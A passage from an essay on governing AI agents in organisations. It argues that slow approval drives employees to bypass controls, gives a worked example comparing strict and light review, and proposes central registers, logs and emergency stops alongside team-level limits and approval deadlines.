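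Delay also leads people to bypass the controls. Bradshaw's imaginary team reused the old service account because it had a deadline, and about half the office workers in Okta's March survey admitted using AI tools without approval. NIST argues that the secure option must also be the easy one for consumers, and the same surely applies to employees. A commenter on NIST's post from Atsign, which builds identity software for agents, wrote that teams adopt bad habits because they are the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon".

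A rough calculation can show when stricter control backfires. Let 1 be the expected harm from a company's agents with no review. Suppose a strict review cuts the harm from the agents it covers by 80%, but a share q of agents escape it, and those cause twice the usual harm because nobody logs or limits them. The total is

0.2(1 − q) + 2q

If 30% escape, this comes to 0.74. If a lighter, faster review only halves harm but just 5% escape it, the result is 0.5 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.58, which is better. With these figures, the strict review is better only if fewer than about 21% escape it. The numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to measure this share because people who avoid the rules rarely report it. Still, it should count the agents outside its register before concluding that a tougher process has made it safer.

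Tomašev and colleagues cite contingency theory, which holds that no organisational structure is best everywhere and that oversight should fit the task. That suggests dividing responsibility for decisions by how much damage they can do. The central office can run the register, the agent identities, the logs and the emergency stop, because these are worth little if every team builds its own. Service owners set ceilings for sensitive systems like payroll. Within those limits, teams can add users, write instructions and schedule reversible tasks without waiting for approval, provided the software enforces the sharing check.

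For requests that need a central decision, the office should commit to a deadline, such as two working days. If it misses the deadline, the request should go to a more senior person. Automatic approval would be quicker, but it could let dangerous requests through whenever the office is overloaded. Meanwhile, the team could use a restricted version of the agent, with test data or read access to material that all its users are already allowed to see. Engineers who can start work while they wait have less reason to paste in a personal password.
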